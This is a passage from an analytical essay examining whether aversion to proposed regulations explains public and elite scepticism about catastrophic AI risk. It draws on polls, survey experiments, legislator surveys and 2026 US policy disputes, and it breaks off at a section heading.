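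After three short tasks, the ChatGPT group was 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity or that the government should limit some forms of it. Using the chatbot apparently caused both changes, even though nobody had proposed a remedy beforehand. An outside influence can therefore create the link between doubting the danger and opposing limits that solution aversion is supposed to explain.

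A shift towards free-market views cannot explain the change, because the ChatGPT group placed itself further to the left and gave more support to government retraining. It is still unclear whether people found the tool harmless and so saw less need for limits, or found it useful, disliked the idea of limits on it, and then played down the threat, which would be solution aversion. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities because the questions about threat and limits came together in random order.

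Using a chatbot to fix an email also provides little evidence about whether a much more capable system could escape human control. The change in people's answers suggests that survey answers about catastrophe may not be considered judgements.

### What people say when they reject the warning

Rethink Priorities took a more direct approach and asked people for their reasons. It showed 1,101 Americans the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The researchers then sorted the written comments of the 342 people who disagreed. A comment could fall under several themes:

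| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fears come from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

No theme covered dislike of regulation or suspicion of the people giving the warning. The researchers created a theme for AI's lack of a physical body even though only two people mentioned it, so complaints about regulation were probably rare. Comments about the technology and what it could do were much more common, at between 23% and 62%. The exact figure is unclear because the themes overlap.

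The few published comments that mention rules don't fit a single pattern. One person thought AI "may need some kind of rules" but said they "shouldn't be overly strict", which hints at dislike of a remedy. Another disagreed with the statement and doubted the danger, partly because they expected regulation to keep AI safe.

The largest group did not necessarily doubt the danger. Many objected to ranking AI with nuclear war and pandemics, or thought climate change was more urgent. Younger people gave this kind of answer more often than older people (43.3% compared with 27.8%). Counting everyone who rejected the statement as a denier of AI risk would therefore exaggerate denial, particularly among the young.

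These comments are good evidence of the arguments people make, but weaker evidence of what causes their doubt. Rethink Priorities points out that people may not know why they hold a view and may invent reasons afterwards. Solution aversion predicts that someone who doubts the danger because they dislike the remedy would sincerely give a technical reason, such as "AI will always rely on humans".

The statement also proposed no remedy, and in 2023 many people would not have had one in mind. A survey that asked the same question after the arguments of September 2026 might find more complaints about regulation. The percentages would probably change in any case, because the participants came from an online panel and were not a representative sample.

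### How much of the doubt could dislike explain?

Even if dislike of a remedy did cause doubt, it could not explain the doubts of people who do not dislike the remedy. In an invented example, 20% of people oppose a remedy. Of these opponents, 60% doubt the danger, compared with 30% of everyone else. Overall doubt is then:

(0.20 × 0.60) + (0.80 × 0.30) = 0.12 + 0.24 = 36%

If the opponents stopped disliking the remedy and became like everyone else, overall doubt would fall to 30%. Dislike of the remedy could therefore account for at most 6 of the 36 points. As a formula, with q for the share who oppose the remedy, a for the share of opponents who doubt the danger, and b for the share of everyone else who doubt it:

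most that dislike could explain = q × (a − b)

This limit attributes the whole difference between the groups to solution aversion and none to reverse causation or a common cause. It assumes that, without their dislike of regulation, opponents would doubt the danger at least as often as other people. If they would doubt it less often, the limit could rise to as much as 12 points, which would include every doubter among the opponents.

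Part of the calculation can use real figures from Quinnipiac's poll, in which 9% opposed independent safety standards and 25% were unconcerned about human survival. Even if every opponent was unconcerned, 16 of those 25 points, nearly two-thirds of the doubt, would come from people who did not oppose the standards. In that extreme case, 17.6% of non-opponents would be unconcerned, and the formula gives a limit of about 7 points.

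The true limit is probably lower, because some opponents of the standards must be worried about AI. Quinnipiac's published summary does not say how many, and a poll of 1,000 people would include only about 90 opponents, which would give a margin of error of about 10 points. The survey by Bullock and colleagues can fill the gap roughly. Suppose that concern and support for each remedy both follow a bell curve in Quinnipiac's sample, and that they have a correlation of 0.6, as perceived risk and support for slowing AI did in 2023. The estimates are then:

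| Remedy | Not in favour | Unconcerned among them | Unconcerned among everyone else | Most that dislike could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards | 9% | 68% | 21% | 4 of 25 points |
| Slowing down or stopping | 23% | 55% | 16% | 9 of 25 points |
| Stopping until safety can be evaluated | 70% | 33% | 5% | 20 of 25 points |

So opponents of a mild rule may be more than three times as likely as other people to doubt the danger and still account for little of the doubt, because there are so few of them. For a complete stop, the calculation rules out almost nothing, because most people did not choose that option and nearly all the doubters are among them.

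The limit for a stop is also too high. The 70% includes people who would merely prefer a slowdown and others who gave no opinion, many of whom may not dislike a stop much. At least 43% of all Americans were concerned about human survival but did not choose stopping. That group should be much smaller if dislike of a stop usually led people to deny the danger. On the AI Policy Institute's question, no more than 18% did not support a halt on smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they can control it, which would put the limit between the first two rows of the table.

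Because nearly everybody in the poll likes the remedy, the same figures put a tight limit on the effect of solution aversion but almost none on that of solution attraction. On the estimates for safety standards, 79% of people who do not oppose them accept the danger or are undecided, compared with 32% of opponents. If the entire difference came from liking the standards, acceptance without that liking would fall from 75% to 32%, a drop of 43 points. An effect that large is very unlikely, since the climate experiments found small ones.

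People may also react to a remedy that the pollster did not mention. Someone can support independent safety standards and still doubt the danger because they suspect that accepting the warning would lead to a ban. That person would count toward the 16 points of doubt that dislike of the standards cannot explain, even though they doubt the danger because they dislike a ban.

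## Do the public arguments over AI risk show this pattern?

Polls count how many people doubt the danger, but public figures who doubt it also publish their reasons. One way to test whether those reasons depend on the remedy is to imagine a harmless one, such as a safety check that costs nothing and delays nobody, and see how much of the argument remains. This would not weaken the claim that AI systems will never seek power, but it would remove nearly all the force of the claim that warnings lead to bad laws.

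Passing the test does not rule out solution aversion, because the reasons people give may not be what caused their belief. Someone who argues only about licensing would fail the test, but may never have denied the danger.

### Doubters who argue about the technology

LeCun's argument does not depend on disliking the proposed remedies. On the Lex Fridman podcast, he argued that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable. *Why They Disagree* sets out his reasoning as a chain of premises: breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, so nobody will keep a decisive lead; people will have AI assistants that block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail; and countermeasures have followed earlier technological breakthroughs. These premises could all be wrong, but they would be no weaker if safety checks were free.

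These premises also give LeCun a reason to oppose restrictions. If people are safe because many good AI systems keep the bad ones in check, a rule that confines the best systems to a few companies could make everyone less safe. In that case, his view of the danger causes his opposition, which is reverse causation. But LeCun also runs an AI company that a slowdown could hurt, and a person with that interest might find those premises easier to believe.

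Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, attacks the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), he finds three fallacies in predictions of doom. People assume that a machine can have general intelligence at all, credit it with human-like goals and a wish to survive, and overrate what superior calculating power could achieve. All three arguments would still apply if the proposed remedy were harmless.

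Policy still seems to be why Mueller took up the subject. The subtitle of the journal version, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Dislike of a policy can lead a scholar to examine a claim he would otherwise have ignored, but his findings may be correct anyway. Any bias would show in what he leaves unexamined, such as equally shaky claims that support policies he likes.

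### Doubters who argue about the remedy

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, put the remedy near the centre of their case. They argue that extreme language about AI can push policymakers into "stringent rules that could chill or cancel beneficial innovation". They also list four signs that panic has coloured a piece of writing:

- quasi-religious or apocalyptic language
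- repeated references to dystopian films, followed by sympathy for violent or drastic action
- calls for sweeping regulation
- a tendency to ignore the downsides of the rhetoric and the proposals

The third sign counts a demand for a strong remedy against the person giving the warning. This is a poor test, because anyone who had calmly concluded that AI could kill everyone would also demand strong measures. If the proposed remedy were harmless, the third sign would disappear and the fourth would lose most of its force, leaving mainly the other two signs, which are complaints about style.

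Yet Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors do not deny that AI is dangerous. They object to the rhetoric and the policies, but write that "algorithmic systems can pose real threats" and that many critics have raised concerns in a level-headed way.

David Sacks comes closer to the pattern. He called the fears a panic when the proposed remedy was a slowdown. He objects to a system of official approval but accepts product liability. At the end of September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. That praise makes little sense if the danger does not exist, so Sacks spoke of the risk differently when the remedy was self-policing.

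This would be solution aversion if his estimate of the danger changed along with the remedy, but his remarks do not include an estimate. He may have thought all along that AI has the ordinary risks of a new product, which liability and self-policing can handle, and that talk of extinction is hysteria. If so, he had no reason to change his mind in September.

### Doubters who want more regulation

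Solution aversion does not predict people who doubt the danger and want stricter rules. One of them is Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher. His *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025) calls the evidence for a path to AGI flimsy and describes the machines as "fragile, not robust". The second judgement has become less accurate as AI systems have improved. But Salvaggio also complains that companies leave users to find out whether software is safe. He holds up the Chevrolet Corvair, whose design flaws led to important changes in how manufacturers built cars, as a model for AI.

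Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch is another. He wants rules on discrimination and deepfakes, and he thinks talk of extinction helped companies escape them. Bode, who complained that public-interest regulators no longer function, is also in this group.

A defender of the theory could reply that these critics may doubt the danger because they dislike a different remedy that people usually attach to it. Salvaggio says that fear of extinction leads to "needlessly complicated regulatory regimes", and Kayser-Bril objects to voluntary rules that companies write for themselves. But nearly everybody dislikes some policy against AI risk, so if any disliked policy counts, solution aversion can explain every doubter and predicts nothing. The theory is more useful as a claim about a specific remedy, such as licensing, and these three critics are exceptions to that version.

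### Do the people giving warnings have something to gain?

Critics have accused people who warn about AI of wanting to shut out competitors, avoid rules on present harms, attract investors or get research funding. Most of these are accusations of bad faith, but solution attraction can occur in people who sincerely believe their own warnings.

Kayser-Bril supports his charge with a chronology. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the words of an open letter about extinction and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules designed by American companies. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

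The order of events fits the accusation but is weak evidence of anyone's intentions. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, so a frightened executive might also sign a call for everyone to stop, then keep building if the others didn't stop. Kayser-Bril himself thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on a plan.

His charge also conflicts with Mollie Hemingway's charge of regulatory capture. Companies seeking capture want strict rules, while companies trying to escape regulation want weak or voluntary ones. Both charges could be true of different companies or different rules, but a critic who accepts both can explain any position a company takes. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the voluntary accord and told reporters that it was only "a start", as Basu reported. If voluntary rules had been his goal, he would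 have had little reason to call the accord only a start.

Some evidence supports the charge about investors. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the promise of a transformative technology as central to the companies' "sales pitch for investment". Basu also reported that in its leaked prospectus, the document a company gives to possible shareholders, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic may have included the warning to advertise the power of its product, or because companies can be sued for failing to disclose a risk, so the warning is weak evidence of what its executives believe.

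In a footnote to a long survey of sceptical arguments, Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy respond to the charge that research money biases warnings about AI risk. They say that few people work on AI safety, and that humanity would be better off if all of them lost their jobs because safety turned out to be easy. This does not answer the charge, because an outcome that is good for humanity can still be bad for a researcher's career. Yampolskiy's own position is a better reply. He argues that permanently controlling a superintelligent system is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. Few people who wanted a grant to solve a problem would call it unsolvable, though this position does suit someone who wants a ban.

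Salvaggio, who has attended conferences on AGI as a sceptic, writes that the AI risk community "is not full of cynics and frauds". This is useful testimony against bad faith because it comes from an opponent, but it does not rule out wishful thinking.

The reverse test, for solution attraction, is whether the person would still give the warning if the remedy had no other benefits. Two writers whom Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote as examples of extreme rhetoric give very different answers.

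Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to shut down the largest computing clusters. He would have them destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. It is hard to imagine anyone wanting that policy for its own sake, so liking the remedy is a poor explanation for his belief in the risk.

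Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal *American Affairs*, proposes an indefinite ban on AI and a permanent prohibition on its advanced use in many industries to preserve "economic security". That goal gives him a reason to support a ban even if AI could never kill anyone. If someone with his views also came to believe that AI could cause human extinction, solution attraction would be a plausible cause, though the belief could equally have come from the evidence.

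### Comparing hundreds of arguments

Handpicked examples can support almost any theory, so studies that cover a whole set of arguments are useful. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models split what each guest said about AI's risks and impacts into premises and conclusions, and a third merged the results. Two people then checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

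The podcast yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the points where the arguments parted. They kept the points that did not depend on any other disagreement, and sorted them by type:

| What the two sides disagreed about | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|
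| Causes: how one thing leads to another | 40.1% |
| Forecasts: what will happen | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% |
| Values: what is desirable | 11.1% |

The most common optimistic argument, made by ten speakers, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Another was that AI lacks the drives that would make it want to harm people, because engineers, not evolution, designed it. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of AI. They disagreed about how quickly it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

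Dislike of regulation did not openly shape these arguments, but the categories would not necessarily show its influence. "Licensing would entrench the biggest companies" is a claim about causes, so this objection to a remedy could be in the same row of the table as a claim about how machines learn. The researchers also selected statements about risks and impacts, which may have excluded remarks that were purely about policy. They say they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do.

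Once the researchers accounted for topic, optimists and pessimists in the study used a similar mix of premises. This counts against the idea that one side openly reasons from values and the other from evidence. Pessimists offered slightly more premises per conclusion, 5.85 compared with 5.47 for optimists.

Taxonomies of scepticism provide less evidence about causes. Yampolskiy's 2021 survey listed common objections, and his later survey with Ambartsoumean groups sceptics by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". One group says advanced AI is too far off to worry about. Others say we understand too little to prepare, other problems matter more, or the feared abilities are impossible. A scheme that assumes every sceptic is mistaken can be a useful index of arguments, but it cannot show that a bias produced them.

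Yampolskiy and his co-author are also inconsistent about motives. In the introduction they hope to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later they write that they "cannot in good faith comment" on whether any sceptic has a hidden agenda. The second statement is sounder, since a list of arguments doesn't show what the speakers wanted to be true.

### Legislators who shared the worry and split over the rules

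If dislike of a remedy leads people to doubt a danger, politicians who dislike regulation should be less worried about AI. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They emailed 7,355 and received answers from 129, about 2%.

| Legislators who | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern | 76% | 70% |
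| Preferred formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Preferred less formal oversight | 33% | 53% |

Another 8% of Republicans preferred to let industry regulate itself. The parties differed much more over regulation than over the risks, contrary to what a strong version of solution aversion predicts. If Republicans were 6 points less concerned than Democrats entirely because of their greater dislike of formal regulation, that dislike would have changed the minds of about one in five of the extra 29% who did not prefer such regulation.

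The sample is too small to be confident of that. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the 95% interval for the gap in concern runs from roughly 10 points in the unexpected direction to 22 points in the expected one, and the interval for the gap over regulation runs from 12 to 46 points. In addition, the question about concern asked about social and ethical risks, not catastrophe.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger survey, which questioned 524 elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, but Democrats consistently supported regulation more.

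OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Officials may have become worried and then wanted rules, which is the reverse of solution aversion. The figures alone can't establish that order, because both attitudes changed between the two surveys.

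Jacobson and colleagues also studied four state laws. The one in Idaho shows what solution aversion might look like in a legislature. In 2019, lawmakers considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The first version would have required proof that the software was free of bias. One legislator replied that bias by characteristics such as nationality did not exist. A lawyer representing criminal defence attorneys called bias in the software "a theoretical potential problem". He opposed the bill because he thought it would block reform of the bail system, which he considered unfair.

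The sponsor then dropped the requirement to prove fairness and asked only for transparency, and the bill passed unanimously. The milder remedy ended the dispute, but it may not have changed anyone's belief about bias. Supporters stopped talking about bias when they dropped the requirement, so opponents no longer had a claim to deny.

The Idaho bill also had a backer that stood to gain from the warning. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurance companies, helped draft the bill. Software that lets more people go free before trial threatens those companies' business, and the coalition's director warned the committee about "black box technology". His interest explains why he was there, but it doesn't tell us whether the software was opaque.

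A 2019 Illinois law required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their interview videos, and it passed with support from both parties. When a 2021 amendment required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, a small bloc of Republicans voted against it. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that early agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a weak rule as a first step, Republicans accept it to fend off a stronger one, and the disagreement returns when somebody proposes the stronger one. Some opponents in Illinois said the reporting rule would burden small businesses, an objection that didn't require them to deny the problem.

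The content of the remedy did not decide every vote, however. In 2022, Colorado passed a strict measure that paused new purchases of facial recognition software by police and public schools. Some legislators who had vocally opposed regulating AI in insurance a year earlier supported it. Six academics had backed the bill, and the companies that make the software had few allies.

### A change of policy in Washington

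The Trump administration initially resisted AI rules. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to discuss safety, adding, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." He put opportunity ahead of safety but did not deny that AI could be dangerous. In June 2026 the administration introduced a nominally voluntary framework for testing advanced models, and in September it signed the accord with the six companies.

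If a mild remedy makes officials more willing to admit a danger, their language should have softened after June. Instead, President Trump's hardened in September. Amodei had just published an essay arguing that the industry was moving too fast, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed him (Hopkins 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei All Asked to Be Slowed*). Within two days, on 13 September, Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen".

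Trump then said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). In ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he called efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy" and described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the word "hoax", because a guardrail is only useful if the risk is real.

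Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump hosted the signing of the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". In Basu's account, he did not take back his remarks about a hoax. He also continued to oppose stronger remedies. A few days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had refused to cooperate with Beijing on AI safety.

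The president publicly doubted the danger most strongly when the proposed remedy was a slowdown, and he accepted a safety agreement once the remedy was self-policing. Solution aversion predicts the stronger doubt in response to a slowdown. It also predicts that he would take the danger more seriously after the agreement, but agreeing to manage a risk is only indirect evidence that he did.

Other explanations fit the same dates. Trump may have rejected a slowdown because he already thought the danger wasn't real, which would be reverse causation. He may also have cared more about the race with China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported him saying that whoever wins with AI wins, and a slowdown would threaten that goal but self-policing would not. A person can reject a slowdown for that reason however dangerous AI is, but calling the danger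 a hoax makes the choice easier to defend in public.

It may also have mattered that the warning came from Amodei. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported five days before the signing that the president's allies were trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) had already described Trump's side of the debate as starkly personal. If Trump objected to Amodei himself, he might have dismissed the same warning whatever remedy came with it.

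The accord also need not reflect any change of belief, since a politician can sign a mild agreement and remain as doubtful as before. It followed what Basu called the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and a president might want to respond to those whatever he thought about extinction. There was also political pressure. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, cited a poll in which 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers".

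We cannot separate these explanations using one case, because the remedy, the messengers, the news and the political pressure all changed within weeks. To tell whether the remedy mattered, we would need to know what Trump would have said on 13 September if the same three executives had given the same warning but asked only for audits.

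## Does presenting a different policy change belief in AI danger?

As of 6 December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given all participants the same account of the danger from AI, presented a different remedy to each group, and then asked how strongly they believed in the danger. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on climate change.

Many experiments have tested how messages change opinions about AI. In most of them, only one group reads a warning, so the groups differ in what they are told about the danger. The largest changed the descriptions of the danger and the remedy together, so it can't isolate the effect of the remedy. These studies still indicate how easily belief in AI's dangers changes and whether a change in that belief also changes views on policy.

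### A forecast and a promise in one statement

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closest. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. About 3,300 of them read no statement. The others read one of three short statements by an invented politician:

- Pessimistic: the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions because of AI and automation, and promised to protect workers.
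- Optimistic: the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology.
- Balanced: the politician called the future uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised to do both things.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, gave two arguments for their answer, and could choose a petition to sign. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed the answers by these amounts, in percentage points:

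| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as an argument | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (could be chance) |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

Each forecast came with a matching promise, so it is unclear which of the two influenced people. Those who read the pessimistic statement may have wanted intervention because the forecast worried them or because they liked the idea of protecting workers.

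The study also lacks a good measure of belief in the danger. Battiston and colleagues asked how AI would affect jobs in general only before people read the statements. Afterwards they asked people only about the chance of losing their own job, and the answers did not differ significantly between the groups. The 12-point rise in mentions of job losses shows that people were thinking about the subject, but not that they thought the losses had become more likely. These measures also concern job loss, which is very different from human extinction.

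Battiston and colleagues found that the effect of the pessimistic statement did not differ significantly by political ideology. A promise to protect workers from technology should appeal more to the left than to the right, so if dislike of the remedy weakened the warning, the statement should have had less effect on the right. The result counts against a large solution-aversion effect, but only weakly. They also report no significant difference among the three countries, although they estimate that the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and only 2.7 in Germany. A gap of 8 points would be unusual by chance, since its margin of error is about 6, but it is one comparison among many.

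The design avoids one weakness of Campbell and Kay's speeches, which sounded like they came from a Republican and a Democrat. 84% of participants did not think the survey was politically oriented, and the rest were equally likely to call it left-wing or right-wing. The question was about the whole survey, not the statement, but the answers suggest that few people saw the politician as partisan.

None of the effects on policy lasted. When 2,991 of the participants answered again about two months later, the groups no longer differed. In the meantime, Americans had elected Donald Trump and the German government had fallen, and these events may have outweighed the effect of reading a few paragraphs about robots.

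### How far a warning moves belief

Evidence suggests that direct warnings modestly change people's belief in AI danger. If they could not, a remedy mentioned alongside a warning would be unlikely to change it either.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

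The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up one point. On the third experiment's ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which is smaller relative to the length of the scale and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

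The answers are harder to interpret because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible but very unlikely could answer high or low.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as Kayser-Bril and others argue. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the third and larger experiment did not reproduce this. Kayser-Bril's complaint was mostly about companies and lawmakers, however, so a survey of the public cannot settle it.

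Very short warnings seem to have less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave some Americans one sentence about AI's dangers, ending with the possibility that it "could spell the end of humanity". Among those who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no such sentence.

Reading a whole article changes opinions more. In May 2024, another team gave about 1,700 Americans a mock news article of roughly 400 words on either the risks or the benefits of AI, while 1,330 others read only a definition. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life on a seven-point scale. The risk article made the ratings 0.80 points worse, and the benefit article made them 0.40 points better.

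Those two figures may be slightly off because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. That may be why the control group ended up so much larger than the article groups, which had 829 and 877 people. Impatient readers were removed only from the article groups, and they may have had different opinions to begin with. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids most of this problem and still gives a large gap of 1.2 points. However, none of the five ratings was about catastrophe.

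In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran their main experiment to test whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave 97 people excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other severe harms.

Afterward, those 97 people had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI had changed. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if opinion of AI's effect on society had changed as if it had not. For confidence in testing, the ratio was about 37.

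The factor of 37 overstates how secure the result for testing is. People answered different questions about testing and control before and after the reading, and everyone got the same set first. If the second set tends to draw gloomier answers, people would appear to have changed their minds even if they hadn't. The question about society was identical both times, so it doesn't have this problem.

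Their alarming text also included a call for action, in a passage that compared AI with nuclear weapons and urged "immediate, proactive measures". Some readers may have reacted to that call, but the averages would not show it if some became more worried and others less. Experiments meant to vary only the danger can easily introduce a remedy this way.

A live talk produced a similar kind of shift. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University before and after Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The talk was based on a book he wrote with Yudkowsky, who wants governments to shut down the largest computing clusters. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly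 severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and the rest kept it the same.

People who knew little about the subject moved most towards the speaker's view, by 12 points on average. But they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, they may have felt some pressure to agree, and there was no comparison group. Association with a drastic remedy evidently did not stop this audience from moving towards the speaker's view, but this is weak evidence about people who would not have attended.

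In their survey, Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", an instruction worth copying. Without it, someone might give a low estimate because they expect regulation to work, as one person in Rethink Priorities' survey did.

Experts may respond differently from the public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly gave 111 AI experts one of four readings. Three were warnings, such as a leading researcher's summary of the problem and a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, meant as a neutral baseline, was a magazine story titled "A New Trick Could Block the Malicious Use of AI". That story describes a technical fix, which is also a remedy, so comparing the warnings with it would mix the effect of a warning with the effect of hearing about a solution.

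The groups also had only about 28 people each. Experts' answers to the survey's five-point questions had a standard deviation of around 1.2, so a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points. It would usually miss an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found, although asking the same experts before and after the reading would make such an effect easier to detect.

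Field did find that experts' views of the danger were correlated with how soon they wanted artificial general intelligence. Those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 in agreement that people can always turn off AI systems that misbehave, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. Being eager for the technology gives someone a reason to dislike a pause and to want the danger to be unreal, but believing that AI can always be turned off is also a good reason to be eager. Experts who were less worried also knew less about AI safety research, which could explain both their views of the danger and their eagerness.

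### When belief in a danger changes, does policy follow?

Experiments that change what people believe about AI can test for reverse causation, and it does happen.

For *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, researchers told 482 people, but not a control group of 511, that AI tools could erode students' quantitative skills. Both groups at first thought the tools would improve those skills. Afterwards, the informed group expected unrestricted use to damage them, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations from the control group. The informed group's own demand for the tools did not change, but its support for collective restrictions rose.

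This did not require anyone to like or dislike a restriction first. Worry about the danger must therefore cause at least some of the support for rules, so surveys that find a link between the two are weaker evidence of solution aversion. The danger in this case was slower progress in mathematics, and people may not respond to the risk of extinction in the same way.

In the experiment with mock news articles, the article about risks raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, compared with a 0.80-point change in expectations about AI's effects. The article about benefits did not reduce support for regulation. Views on policy seem firmer than views about the technology, as they were in the climate experiments and as solution aversion requires. But the same pattern would appear if most people wanted some regulation whatever they thought of AI.

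Surveys find the same link but don't show which attitude came first. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein and four co-authors asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would gain and lose from AI, then sorted them into four groups by their answers. Dolan (2026) reported the results for the psychology news site PsyPost in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. People who saw AI as an economic threat preferred policies that would delay or stop job losses, such as heavy regulation or outright bans, while optimists preferred retraining and other help for workers to adapt.

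Dolan writes that voters tend to adopt their leaders' view of a new technology, but one survey at one time cannot show that they do. The beliefs did line up with party, whereas Republicans and Democrats mostly agree in the polls on human survival. Jobs and prices are already party issues, so people may find it easier to place an economic argument about AI on the left or right than an argument about extinction.

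Some of the same researchers have started a two-year project to track Americans' beliefs about AI at work, announced in *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro 2026). If it follows the same people, it could show whether those who come to fear job losses later support restrictions, or the other way round. The team has also used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a choice independently to separate their effects. But *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues) used it to study AI's economic costs and benefits, not remedies for catastrophe.

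### Which warning makes people act

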